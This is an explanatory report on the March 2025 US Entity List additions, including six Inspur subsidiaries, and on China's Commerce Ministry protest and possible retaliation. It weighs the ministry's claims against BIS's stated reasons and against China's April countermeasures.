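# China's Commerce Ministry and the March 2025 US Entity List additions, including Inspur

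## What the United States did on 25 March 2025, and why Inspur was on the list

On 25 March 2025 the United States Department of Commerce added 80 foreign parties, nearly all of them companies and research institutes, to its Entity List. Anyone sending covered goods, software or technology to a listed party needs a US licence first. Six of the 80 are subsidiaries of Inspur Group, the conglomerate behind China's largest server maker. Servers are the computers that fill data centres and handle most of the training and running of artificial intelligence (AI) models. The batch was the first of Donald Trump's second term, as Caixin Global noted in *U.S. Adds Dozens More Chinese Firms to Trade Blacklist* (2025).

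China's Ministry of Commerce (the Commerce Ministry, or MOFCOM) objected the next day and promised "necessary measures". The ministry speaks for China in trade disputes and runs the country's own export controls and company blacklists, so it can respond to a US listing with similar restrictions of its own.

### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, maintains the Entity List. The End-User Review Committee decides which names go on it. Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the BIS rule that named the Inspur companies, describes how the committee votes. It can add a name by majority vote, but removing or changing one requires a unanimous vote, so a single department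 can block a removal.

To add a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard requires much less than proof, and a party can be listed over the risk of conduct that has not happened yet. BIS publishes its conclusion and a few sentences of reasons, but not the underlying facts. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows it to list a party by final rule, so it does not have to give warning or invite comments beforehand.

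Listing a company mainly restricts its suppliers. Whether American or foreign, they need a licence to export, re-export or transfer within a country any item "subject to the EAR" (the US Export Administration Regulations) if it is going to the listed company. Most of the usual licence exceptions do not apply. A listing does not freeze the company's assets, and Americans may still buy from it.

How much a listing hurts depends on the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) stated policy for reviewing licence applications, which varies by entry. For example, *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added units of the Chinese genetics company BGI but allowed case-by-case review for items needed to detect and treat infectious disease. A "presumption of denial" is harsher, because BIS will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under a "policy of denial",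 BIS simply refuses.

### The 80 additions

The additions came in two rules. The first took effect on 25 March and has 12 entries, all related to AI and supercomputing. The second, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), took effect on 28 March and has 70. Together, the 82 entries cover 80 parties, because Mohammad Reza Rajabi and his firm, Silk Road Trading Company, are each listed under both China and Iran in the second rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore counted 68 new parties in that rule in *The Trump Administration Targets China, Iran and Pakistan* (2025).

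The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) sorts the 80 entities by reason for listing. The right-hand column below comes from matching those categories with the names in the two rules.

| Reason BIS gave | Parties | With an entry under China |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for users close to China's military industry | 12 | 11 |
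| Unsafeguarded nuclear activities (Pakistan) | 13 | 1 |
| Ballistic missile programme (Pakistan) | 7 | 0 |
| Acquiring US items for China's military modernisation | 27 | 27 |
| Acquiring US items for China's quantum technology | 7 | 7 |
| Selling to suppliers of listed companies such as Huawei | 2 | 2 |
| Procurement for Iran's defence industry and drones | 2 | 2 |
| Links to the Test Flying Academy of South Africa | 10 | 3 |
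| **Total** | **80** | **53** |

Of the 80 parties, 53 have an entry under China, which includes Hong Kong. Adding Inspur's Taiwan unit gives 54, the same as Caixin Global's figure. The heading shows where BIS places a party, which may differ from the party's nationality or the country that benefits. Rajabi, for example, is listed under China, but BIS added him because it accused him of trying to obtain US goods for Iran.

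Despite the title of the press release, AI and advanced computing account for only 12 of the names. The largest group, the 27 parties in the military modernisation category, includes the Air Force Engineering University and the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute. BIS tied members of this group to work such as hypersonic weapons and modelling weapons' effects. Two of the seven quantum companies had supplied dilution refrigerators, which cool quantum systems, to Chinese parties already on the list. The South African flying academy had itself been on the list since June 2023 for training Chinese military forces using Western and NATO sources.

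### What the rule did to the Inspur companies

The most important of the six Inspur names is Inspur Electronic Information Industry Co. (Inspur Electronic), the group's server maker, which also goes by Inspur Information and IEIT Systems. The others are Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry Co., Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong) Co., Inspur (HK) Electronics Co., Inspur Software Co. and Inspur Taiwan. BIS listed many aliases and addresses for some of them. Inspur Electronic's entry has eight aliases and about twenty addresses, including a mirror factory in Hong Kong.

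BIS gave a single reason for listing all six. It said they had helped Inspur develop supercomputers for military end use, mainly by obtaining or trying to obtain American goods for supercomputer projects of "the Chinese government and/or military". The quoted phrase is broader than military end use, since it would also cover a civilian ministry's supercomputer. BIS did not name a machine, a purchase or a military customer, and it did not distinguish the software company's actions from the server maker's, so outsiders have no means of checking the accusation.

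Suppliers to the listed entities need a licence for every item subject to US export regulations, including goods that ordinarily need none, and BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial.

All six entries also have a footnote 4 designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain goods made outside the United States with US technology. Without it, a supplier could in some cases avoid the US rules by making the product abroad. That would leave a large gap in the controls, because factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the advanced processors and memory chips in AI servers.

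Goods already aboard a carrier on 25 March under an actual order could continue to their destination without the new licence until 24 April.

This was more severe than the treatment of some other parties in the same rule. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, was listed with an associated company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, which sounds at least as serious as the charge against Inspur. They too face a licence requirement for all items and have the footnote 4 mark, but their applications face only a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to the 27 parties in the military modernisation category.

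BIS applied the policy of denial to the six Inspur companies and to four others that it connected with exascale supercomputers, which can do about a billion billion calculations a second. Those four, Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin, had provided manufacturing capacity to Sugon, a Chinese server maker on the list since 2019. BIS did not explain why it used two grades, but each of the ten companies in the stricter one had supported a supercomputer builder that was already on the list.

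It is hard to tell how far the grades differ in practice. Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, published the same day, simply described licences for listed companies as "likely to be denied".

### Inspur's American suppliers

Inspur built its servers around processors bought from other companies, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose graphics chips do the heavy computation in AI. It was a very large customer. Inspur Electronic had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021, and the market research firm IDC ranked the group third in the world among server suppliers in late 2022. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Inspur and 27 other Chinese entities added to U.S. trade blacklist*, put the group second worldwide in AI servers and cited Chinese analysts who credited it with more than half of the Chinese market.

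Besides buying American chips, Inspur set up a joint venture with Cisco's Hong Kong subsidiary in 2016 and a $145 million one with IBM's Chinese investment arm in 2018, holding 51 percent of each, according to AJOT's *In Blacklisting Inspur, US Targets Partner Used by Intel and IBM*. Inspur also began working with Intel on cloud technology in 2022.

In 2020 the Pentagon put Inspur on a list of companies it linked to the Chinese military. Data Center Dynamics reported in *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur* that Intel briefly stopped selling chips to the company, then resumed because the list came with no sanctions. In 2021 President Biden barred Americans from investing in Inspur. Neither step restricted what American companies could sell to it.

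### The gap left in 2023

On 2 March 2023, BIS added Inspur Group and 27 other Chinese parties to the Entity List. BIS said Inspur had acquired, or tried to acquire, US-origin items in support of China's military modernisation. Inspur's entry was marked footnote 4, with a presumption of denial for licence applications. Neither of the March 2025 rules changed that entry, so the subsidiaries ended up on stricter terms than their parent.

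The restrictions in the 2023 entry, however, did not automatically apply to Inspur Electronic, which ran the server business. An Entity List entry covers the legal entity it names. The 2023 entry named the parent company, and Inspur Electronic was a separate company with its own stock market listing.

*US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur*, published by Al Jazeera, reported that suppliers were still trying to work out which sales were allowed a week later. A sale to Inspur Electronic could still break the rules if the goods were likely to end up with the parent, or if the parent counted as a party to the deal. The two companies shared a corporate address, which made either possibility hard to rule out. A Commerce Department spokesperson called shipments to related entities a "red flag" because of the risk of diversion. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer who works with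 chip firms, said many of his clients had paused shipments to the subsidiaries.

AMD said it was seeking clarification. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia would follow the controls closely and would "probably be working with other partners". She did not say whether it had stopped shipping to Inspur's units.

Some former senior officials saw a major loophole in this arrangement because listed companies could keep buying American goods through unlisted subsidiaries, according to a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report that 6do.world reposted. Inspur Electronic announced plans to move its headquarters address away from its parent's. Suppliers must make extra checks before shipping to a company that shares an address with a listed one, so the move would have removed one of the more obvious warning signs.

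In March 2023, the Commerce Department said it was reviewing Inspur's entry and would update it "as appropriate". It added the subsidiaries to the Entity List two years later.

It is not clear how much American technology Inspur Electronic bought in those two years. In March 2025 Reuters could not immediately determine whether Nvidia and AMD had continued to supply the subsidiaries. Nvidia declined to comment and AMD did not immediately respond. The 2023 listing did not cripple the business. Digitimes reported record revenue for the first half of 2024, driven by the AI boom, with gross margin at a new low. But revenue is weak evidence of how much American technology the company bought, because it doesn't show whose chips were in the machines.

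### Who owned what, and the company BIS did not name

The March 2025 rule extended the restrictions to the six Inspur companies it named, but not to Aivres, a California server maker with origins in the same group.

The ownership chain has to be pieced together from company filings and press reports. Inspur Electronic described Aivres Systems as its wholly owned US distribution unit in its August 2023 interim report, Asia Times found. An earlier filing had used the name Inspur Systems. The next annual report, in April 2024, mentioned neither Aivres nor any US operations. Aivres kept the same offices and staff after the name change, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation.

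The Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres's parent company is one-third owned by Inspur, according to PC Gamer's November 2025 summary, *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...*. If that parent is Inspur Electronic, as the 2023 filing suggests, then Inspur Group owned about a third of Inspur Electronic, which owned all of Aivres.

The second link is doubtful. Asia Times took the same Journal report to mean that Inspur owned 33 percent of Aivres itself, and quoted a financial columnist who believed that Aivres was no longer a subsidiary of Inspur Electronic but a sister company. On either reading, a third is a minority holding. That would matter in September 2025, when the United States tried, through its affiliates rule, to cover companies at least half owned by listed parties.

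BIS did not say why it left Aivres out. One likely reason is that the 2018 Act provides for a list of foreign persons, and Aivres is an American company. When Nvidia sells chips to a buyer in California, that is a domestic sale, and the export rules generally apply only when the finished servers leave the country. The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024, before the listing, to February 2026, almost a year after it.

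## What the Commerce Ministry said, and how its arguments stand up

The Commerce Ministry answered on Wednesday, 26 March 2025, with a short online statement from an unnamed spokesperson. The full Chinese text did not turn up in a search, so the wording here comes from English-language news reports. The fullest of them is CGTN's *China opposes U.S. addition of Chinese entities to export control list* (2025), which reprints a dispatch by the state news agency Xinhua. The spokesperson made four claims about the US move:

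- It aims to suppress and restrict foreign entities and deprives other countries of their development rights.
- It will severely harm the legitimate rights of the entities concerned.
- It will undermine the stability and security of the global supply chain.
- It makes it harder to solve problems through dialogue and cooperation.

The spokesperson then urged the United States to stop immediately and promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese entities.

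The spokesperson does not name Inspur or any other company in any of the English reports. A China Daily article, *US blacklisting of more Chinese firms threatens global supply chains* (Zhong, 2025), mentions the six Inspur subsidiaries and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), but only as background supplied by the reporter. So the ministry neither vouched for Inspur nor denied BIS's accusations against it. It objected on behalf of a group that included both a publicly traded server maker and the Air Force Engineering University.

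The reports disagree about whose development was at stake. In Xinhua's version, the United States was depriving other countries of development rights. Zhong assigns the right to the foreign entities themselves, as does *China vows to protect its entities' rights against US export restrictions* (2025), from the regulatory news service MLex. A country's claim to develop is much broader and vaguer than a company's claim to do business, and only the Chinese wording could show which one the ministry meant.

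### Was the aim to hold China back?

BIS gave military reasons for the listings. The first objective in its press release was to restrict the Chinese Communist Party's ability to develop high-performance computing and quantum technology "for military applications". The second was to impede China's hypersonic weapons programme. BIS said it listed Inspur for helping with supercomputers for military use.

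Parts of the same Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release fit the ministry's account better. Its title mentions restrictions on China's "Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities" but not the military. In the release, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick talked about foreign militaries and threats to American lives, then added that the department would keep driving innovation so that US economic strength "remains unparalleled". He did not give economic strength as a reason for listing anyone, but he raised it alongside security. BIS objected that the seven quantum companies were advancing China's quantum capabilities, which have military applications, but did not connect the companies to a particular weapon in the release.

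The breadth of the restrictions also helps the ministry's case. The Inspur subsidiaries sell servers and software to ordinary businesses, yet BIS will refuse licences for everything they want to buy, whatever the purpose. BIS can make exceptions for civilian uses, as it did in 2023 for BGI purchases related to infectious disease. The usual defence of a blanket ban is that a processor works equally well in a bank's data centre and a weapons laboratory, and a supplier in California can't see where it ends up. That is a reasonable argument, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that a control with a military purpose will hold back a lot of civilian computing.

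The ministry's claim is harder to apply to the rest of the batch. BIS listed 30 of the 80 parties over Pakistan's nuclear and missile programmes or the South African flying academy, and few people would describe weapons programmes or military flight training as economic development. The ministry did not discuss any individual cases.

Neither side published evidence that would settle the question of motive. BIS did not release its underlying facts, and the ministry, at least in the reported versions of its remarks, did not dispute that the companies had done military work. The press release shows that the United States wanted to limit a Chinese capability as well as stop particular purchases, but it doesn't show that the military reasons were an excuse. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that worries about military supercomputers has a motive to slow down supercomputing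 in general.

### The companies' lawful rights

The spokesperson did not identify the rights in question or the law that protects them. The ministry was much more specific about tariffs. The next day, its spokesperson He Yadong told reporters that US tariffs on Chinese goods seriously violated World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, that China had filed a complaint with the WTO, and that the United States had agreed on 14 March to hold consultations. His remarks are in the ministry's English transcript, *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (March 27, 2025)*. The reported statement on the Entity List additions mentions no rule, complaint or forum.

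The claim is more persuasive as a complaint about procedure. The companies had no warning and no chance to comment. A listed party can ask for removal, but the published rule doesn't show which facts the party needs to rebut, and a single department can block the request.

A practical reason to give no warning is that a company expecting to lose its suppliers would stock up first. Unlike most of the others, Inspur Electronic had known for two years that its parent's entry was under review, so its own listing can hardly have been a great surprise. Still, a general warning that rules may change does not give a company a chance to answer an accusation.

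In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese entities from its Unverified List, a separate and milder list of parties that US officials have been unable to check. The ministry welcomed this as a sign that the two sides could deal with specific concerns through communication, according to Xinhua's *China opposes US' inclusion of 36 firms on entry list* (2022). However, a company can leave the Unverified List once officials have checked it, while an Entity List entry is harder to undo because it rests on a finding about what the company did or might do.

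### Global supply chains

The ministry offered no support for its third claim. The reported statement has no figures and no examples of products or suppliers that the listings would affect.

The ministry could have found some evidence to support its argument. Inspur bought processors in very large numbers, and some suppliers had paused shipments to its subsidiaries as early as 2023. Because the March 2025 rule also covered certain foreign-made goods, suppliers in several countries had to check their orders, and some probably lost a big customer.

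That disrupts Inspur and the companies that sold to it, but "global" instability is a much bigger claim. If Inspur can't buy a processor, the manufacturer may well sell it to somebody else, particularly when AI chips are scarce. The effect on the rest of the world would depend on how quickly buyers and sellers found each other, which the ministry didn't discuss.

The ministry's past use of the phrase is another reason for doubt. When BIS listed six Chinese entities over military airships in February 2023, the ministry said that this kind of practice undermined the security and stability of global supply chains (Liu, 2023, *Commerce Ministry strongly criticizes US 'entity list' measures*). It made the same complaint about a batch of 59 in 2020. Because the ministry gave the same warning for six organisations as for 59, the warning is of little use for judging how much damage a particular batch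 will do.

Chinese state media also carried predictions that the restrictions would do little lasting harm. Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities* (2025) quoted Bao Jianyun, a political economist at Renmin University of China, who said US disruptions would not hinder China's technology in the long run and could push its companies to become more self-reliant. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told the paper that the restrictions would not change the general trend of technological progress. Neither man was speaking for the ministry, and China could suffer severe harm now and still recover later. But the paper gave its readers both a warning of serious damage and a reassurance that it wouldn't matter much.

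### Dialogue, and the call on the same day

The ministry's last claim was that the listings were "not conducive to creating an atmosphere" in which the two countries could resolve their problems. On the day it published this, Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's lead official on trade with the United States, held a video call with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer at the US side's request.

Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video talks with U.S. trade representative* (2025) carries the Chinese summary of the call, which the Commerce Ministry released as a separate statement, according to Zhong. He Lifeng expressed "grave concern" about the extra US tariffs imposed over fentanyl, the "reciprocal" tariffs that Washington was proposing, and a Section 301 investigation. Section 301 of US trade law allows the Trade Representative to investigate foreign trade practices and respond with tariffs.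 The Entity List appears in neither this summary nor the American one, USTR's *Readout of Ambassador Jamieson Greer’s Meeting with China’s Vice Premier He Lifeng* (2025), which describes an introductory meeting at which Greer raised his own concerns about China's trade policies.

This may not mean much, because governments choose what to put in these summaries, and He Lifeng may have raised the listings without either side mentioning it afterwards. Greer's office does not run export controls, so he was also the wrong person to complain to. Tariffs were also the more urgent problem. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reported that President Trump had already raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 20 percent and was preparing another round for the following week.

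The call shows that the listings did not stop the two governments from talking. Both agreed to keep in touch, and the Chinese summary includes a hope that Washington would soon return to "equal consultation". The ministry had only said that the atmosphere would suffer, which is almost impossible to test. The summaries suggest that Beijing did not want to make the Entity List a public issue in its first exchange with Greer.

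The English transcript of the ministry's regular press conference on 27 March also contains no discussion of the listings. He Yadong said at the start that he had no briefing to make, and the three questions in the transcript were about the ministry's meetings with foreign executives, the WTO consultations and a visit by the US senator Steve Daines. The transcript may be abridged, so a reporter may have asked about the listings.

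The first answer helps explain the setting. Ministry leaders had just met executives from more than 20 multinationals, including Apple and the American chip company Qualcomm, and encouraged them to keep investing in China. He Yadong also said that China was ready for "candid dialogue" with the United States. A heated public dispute over American technology would have been awkward for the ministry that week.

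### What other Chinese bodies said

The Foreign Ministry was harsher. At its daily briefing on 26 March, a Reuters reporter asked how China responded to the listings and whether it would take countermeasures. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the US action an abuse of export controls, "typical hegemonism" and a serious violation of international law. He also said the United States had falsely accused China of acting against US national security. Like the Commerce Ministry, he cited no particular treaty or rule.

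Asked about countermeasures, Guo said China would take "necessary steps" to protect its companies, without saying yes or no, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2025* (2025). Some coverage made his answer sound firmer. In a summary line at the top of Nukta's *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export restrictions list*, the ministry promises "to take countermeasures", but the article itself refers only to necessary measures.

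Guo didn't name Inspur either, though in March 2023 his colleague Mao Ning specifically defended Inspur and BGI as "legitimate and lawful" companies, according to Radio Free Asia's *US blacklists 28 more Chinese firms* (2023). It is not clear why the Foreign Ministry defended the parent company by name but not its subsidiaries. This may be partly because the reporter asked only about "dozens of Chinese entities".

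The Chinese embassy in Washington had already responded on 25 March, demanding that the United States stop "using military-related issues as pretexts" for politicising trade and technology. Unlike the Commerce Ministry, the embassy addressed BIS's stated reasons, but it did not explain why it considered them pretexts.

The most specific reply came from BAAI, one of the listed organisations. It said it was "shocked", called the decision groundless and asked the US government to withdraw it. BAAI described itself as a private non-profit that shared all its research openly and took part in international discussions of AI safety. This partly answers the charge that it had developed AI models and chips for defence purposes, but armed forces can use openly published models, and general openness doesn't rule out a particular military project. However, BIS had not published a more detailed allegation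 for BAAI to rebut.

Inspur Group did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Nukta reported.

### Which phrases were new

The ministry has responded to Entity List additions for years, and much of its March 2025 statement was standard language. The comparison below uses reports of six earlier responses. Three have already come up, from December 2020, December 2022 and February 2023. Xinhua's *US move to blacklist 59 Chinese companies firmly opposed* (2020) reports the December 2020 response, which was about 59 entities. Xinhua's *China opposes US placing Chinese entities on export control list* (2024) and *MOC* (2024) report the two from 2024.

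The sixth, from 3 March 2023, is the most useful because the ministry gave it the day after BIS listed Inspur Group. Liu (2023), in *MOC*, and Xinhua's *China urges US to cease unreasonable suppression of Chinese enterprises* (2023) both covered it. The ministry was responding to two rounds of US listings together, and neither report says it named Inspur.

| Ministry's answer | Chinese entities listed | US stretches "national security" | Harm to supply chains | Right to develop | Harm to dialogue | "Necessary measures" |
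|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 59 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| December 2022 | 36 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| February 2023 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| March 2023 | Two rounds, including Inspur Group | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| August 2024 | Number not given | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| October 2024 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| March 2025 | "Dozens" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

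These are translated news reports, several of them paraphrased, so a "No" means only that the report doesn't contain the phrase.

Two of the four claims had been made before. The supply chain complaint appears in every row of the table. The ministry had also complained of damage to companies' rights in February 2023, March 2023 and October 2024, and the October 2024 wording is very close to that of March 2025. The accusation that Washington wanted to suppress foreign companies was also old.

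The accusation that the United States was taking away a right to develop appears to have been new, since the ministry had not made it before in these reports. It had made similar points. In December 2022 it said that export controls should not obstruct the use of science and technology for development, and in March 2023 it said that the listings were hindering the growth of the world economy.

The sentence about dialogue was also new. It fits the timing, since Trump had been back in office for just over two months and the two governments were only starting to talk about trade.

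When the United States listed Inspur in March 2023, the ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security, of "unilateralism and protectionism" and of "economic bullying". None of these charges appear in reports of the March 2025 statement, so the ministry seems to have responded more mildly to the listing of Inspur's subsidiaries, even though BIS put them on stricter terms than their parent. A plausible reason is that it wanted to keep talks going, though no official gave one. By September 2025, in *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, the ministry was again accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

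The promise of "necessary measures" was the most routine part of the statement. Besides the answers in the table, the ministry used the phrase in July 2021, after the United States listed 23 Chinese entities (Al Arabiya, *China condemns ‘unreasonable suppression’ as US expands economic blacklist*, 2021), and in August 2022, after it listed seven organisations, mostly in space and aerospace (Liu, *China opposes US' inclusion of firms to entity list*, 2022). In March 2024 the ministry made the promise before any new listing had been announced. A day after Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was considering restrictions on chip companies linked to Huawei, a ministry spokesperson said China would take necessary measures "as appropriate" (Export Compliance Daily, *China Warns US Against Possible New Export Controls on Chip Firms*, 2024).

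## Whether China retaliated

China announced no measure that it tied to the March 2025 listings. It acted against American goods and companies on 4 April, ten days after the listings, but most of the evidence connects those measures to the 34 percent "reciprocal" tariff on Chinese imports that President Trump had announced on 2 April.

### What the ministry could do

China's closest equivalent of the Entity List is its export control list. Chinese exporters may not send dual-use items (goods, technology and services with both civilian and military uses) to foreign parties on this list. The law firm alert *China's Comprehensive Retaliation Against U.S. Tariffs* by Jin, Friedman and colleagues (2025) explains that the list targets importers and end users that China considers a risk to its national security, or that break its rules on end use.

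The Unreliable Entity List can do more damage, since it can bar a foreign company from all trade with China and all new investment there. China can list companies that endanger its sovereignty or security, and also those that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese companies or discriminate against them. An American chip company that stopped supplying Inspur might, in principle, fit the second description.

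The ministry can also restrict mineral exports, a powerful tool because American manufacturers have few other suppliers. For example, China provided 63 percent of US imports of antimony, a metal with many defence uses, according to *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

When China uses one of these tools soon after a US action, it may be retaliating, but timing alone doesn't prove it. The clearest evidence is a Chinese government statement that the measure responds to a particular US action, which makes the measure a tied retaliation. In June 2026, for example, the ministry said it had listed ten US entities "in response to" a US list of Chinese military companies (MOFCOM, 2026).

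### The mineral ban of December 2024

The Inspur listings are best compared with those of four months earlier. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced that it was adding 140 entities to the Entity List, most of them Chinese, according to the Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2024). The ministry promised "necessary measures" the same day, in a statement that Longport reposted as *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answered reporters' questions* (2024).

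One day later, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) prohibited exports of dual-use items to US military users or for military purposes. It also stopped, "in principle", exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened checks on graphite.

The notice gives national security and non-proliferation as its reasons and does not mention the US listings. The ministry's spokesperson came closer to linking the two. According to Global Times, before announcing the restrictions the spokesperson complained that the United States had abused export controls and put multiple Chinese companies on sanctions lists, but this referred to US conduct "in recent years", not the 140 names in particular. On 5 December the spokesperson He Yadong again condemned US controls and called the ban a "reasonable measure" to protect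 China's security and development interests, according to MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce holds Regular Press Conference (December 5, 2024)* (2024).

Strictly speaking, even this ban was not retaliation tied to the US move. However, Chinese experts told Global Times that it was a countermeasure, and CSIS called it a direct response.

The December package is an imperfect comparison for March 2025 because it also restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software. China may have been reacting to those controls more than to the list of names. CSIS describes two earlier Chinese restrictions, on gallium and germanium in July 2023 and on graphite that October, as responses to broad US chip controls. The March 2025 rules only added names, which was a smaller provocation.

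The ban also stopped less trade than it appeared to. China had sent no unwrought or wrought gallium or germanium to the United States in the previous year, and its antimony shipments had already fallen by 97 percent under earlier restrictions. CSIS therefore judged the announcement largely symbolic. Still, the ban shows that the ministry could act within a day when it wanted to, and that its officials were willing to mention US blacklists when explaining its actions.

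### From 26 March to 2 April 2025

Nothing similar happened after the March listings. Jin and colleagues' dated table of China's countermeasures has no entry between 4 March and 4 April. They were tracking responses to tariffs, so they might have left out a measure that responded only to the Entity List. But the ministry announced no countermeasure at its 27 March press conference either.

The next press conference, on 3 April, was the first after Trump's tariff announcement. He Yadong again had nothing to announce. Two of the six reporters in MOFCOM's 3 April transcript (2025) asked about the United States, one about its tariff on cars and the other about whether the two governments would hold talks on tariffs. In reply to the second, He Yadong cited the video call between He Lifeng and Greer on 26 March. The ministry had also protested the listings on 26 March, but he did not mention them.

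### The measures of 4 and 9 April

China announced most of its response on 4 April and added to it on 9 April, after Trump raised the reciprocal tariff from 34 to 84 percent.

| Date | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Extra 34 percent tariff on all US goods | The US "reciprocal tariffs" of 2 April |
| 4 April | Export licences for items related to seven rare earths | National security and non-proliferation |
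| 4 April | 16 US entities added to the export control list | National security and non-proliferation |
| 4 April | 11 US companies added to the Unreliable Entity List | Military technology cooperation with Taiwan |
| 9 April | Extra tariff raised to 84 percent | The US increase to 84 percent |
| 9 April | 12 US entities added to the export control list | National security and non-proliferation |
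| 9 April | 6 US companies added to the Unreliable Entity List | Arms sales to Taiwan or military technology cooperation with it |

China's tariffs were clearly retaliation for specific US actions. The Customs Tariff Commission of the State Council (2025) opens its order with the US announcement of 2 April, which it calls "a typical unilateral bullying practice". The 9 April order, as quoted in Freight & Trade Alliance's *Chinese Government increase tariff measures by a further 50% on imported goods* (2025), also opens with the US increase. On 11 April, after another US increase, China raised its rate to 125 percent and said it would not respond to any further increases.

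The official reasons for the other measures mention neither tariffs nor the Entity List. MOFCOM's *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025) requires a licence to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium, along with many of their alloys, compounds and magnets. The licence requirement applies to every destination, unlike the 2024 mineral ban.

The ministry said the 16 entities on the export control list had engaged in activities that "may endanger China's national security and interests", but it did not describe the activities (MOFCOM, *The Spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce responded to a reporter's question*, 2025). In a separate answer about the 11 companies on the Unreliable Entity List (2025), it named two drone makers, Skydio and BRINC Drones, and said all 11 had cooperated with Taiwan on military technology despite China's strong opposition.

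The ministry repeated both explanations on 9 April, according to Global Times' *China adds 12 US entities to export control list* (2025). It put six companies on the Unreliable Entity List that day. Four of them, Sierra Nevada Corporation, Cyberlux, Edge Autonomy and Hudson Technologies, were also among the 16 names from 4 April that Thomson Reuters published. The ministry therefore made 45 new entries over the two days, covering at most 41 companies.

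### Did the April measures also answer the March listings?

There is a reasonable case that China retaliated. The Commerce Ministry had promised to act, and within ten days it was blacklisting American companies. It could have been responding to both the US listings and the tariffs, and Beijing had good reason to wait for the large tariff announcement expected on 2 April before responding to either. The lack of an official link to the US listings doesn't rule this out, since the ministry's December 2024 notice also didn't mention the US listings made the day before.

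The main problem with this reading is that China had already done much the same before BIS listed Inspur's subsidiaries. On 4 February, after Trump's first fentanyl tariff, China responded with tariffs, controls on five minerals and two additions to the Unreliable Entity List. When Trump raised the tariff from 10 to 20 percent in early March, China responded on 4 March with a larger package of tariffs on American farm goods, 15 additions to the export control list and 10 to the Unreliable Entity List. A month later it added 16 and 11 to the same lists. The blacklistings of 9 April also followed a tariff increase. China was adding companies to its lists with each round of tariffs, so its April additions can be explained without BIS's March listings.

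The ministry's legal grounds for its April listings also suggest that it was not responding to Inspur's listing. It could have accused American suppliers of cutting off or discriminating against Chinese companies, which would have fitted Inspur's situation. According to Jin and colleagues, China had cited discriminatory practices when it listed two US companies in February. In April it cited Taiwan instead, and the targets included drone makers and defence contractors.

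The ministry had an obvious opportunity to mention the Entity List at its press conference on 10 April. MOFCOM's 10 April transcript (2025) includes questions from ten news organisations, several of which asked about retaliation. CNBC asked what measures the ministry had in mind when it promised to "fight till the end", and Bloomberg asked about a report that China had six further moves ready. The spokesperson, He Yongqian, said China had taken "firm countermeasures" and would take more, but discussed them only in connection with tariffs.

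Some of her language resembled the protest of 26 March. She said nobody could deny the Chinese people's "legitimate right to development", and she urged the United States to create an "atmosphere" for dialogue. Both themes had seemed new in the March statement. They were probably the ministry's talking points that spring, though their return in answers about tariffs might mean that the ministry saw the two disputes as part of one campaign against China.

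News coverage also favoured the tariff explanation. Caixin's *China Hits Back With 34% Tariff on U.S. Goods, Blacklists Defense Firms* (2025) described the new levy as part of a retaliatory package against the reciprocal tariffs. The March listings may have hardened attitudes in Beijing. There is no positive evidence that they influenced the choice of names, though nobody outside the government can rule out that they influenced a few.

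### The Geneva agreement and the first suspension

In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to undo part of the escalation. China promised to suspend or lift the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had introduced since 2 April, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025). The law firm White & Case (2025) pointed out that the statement did not specify the measures.

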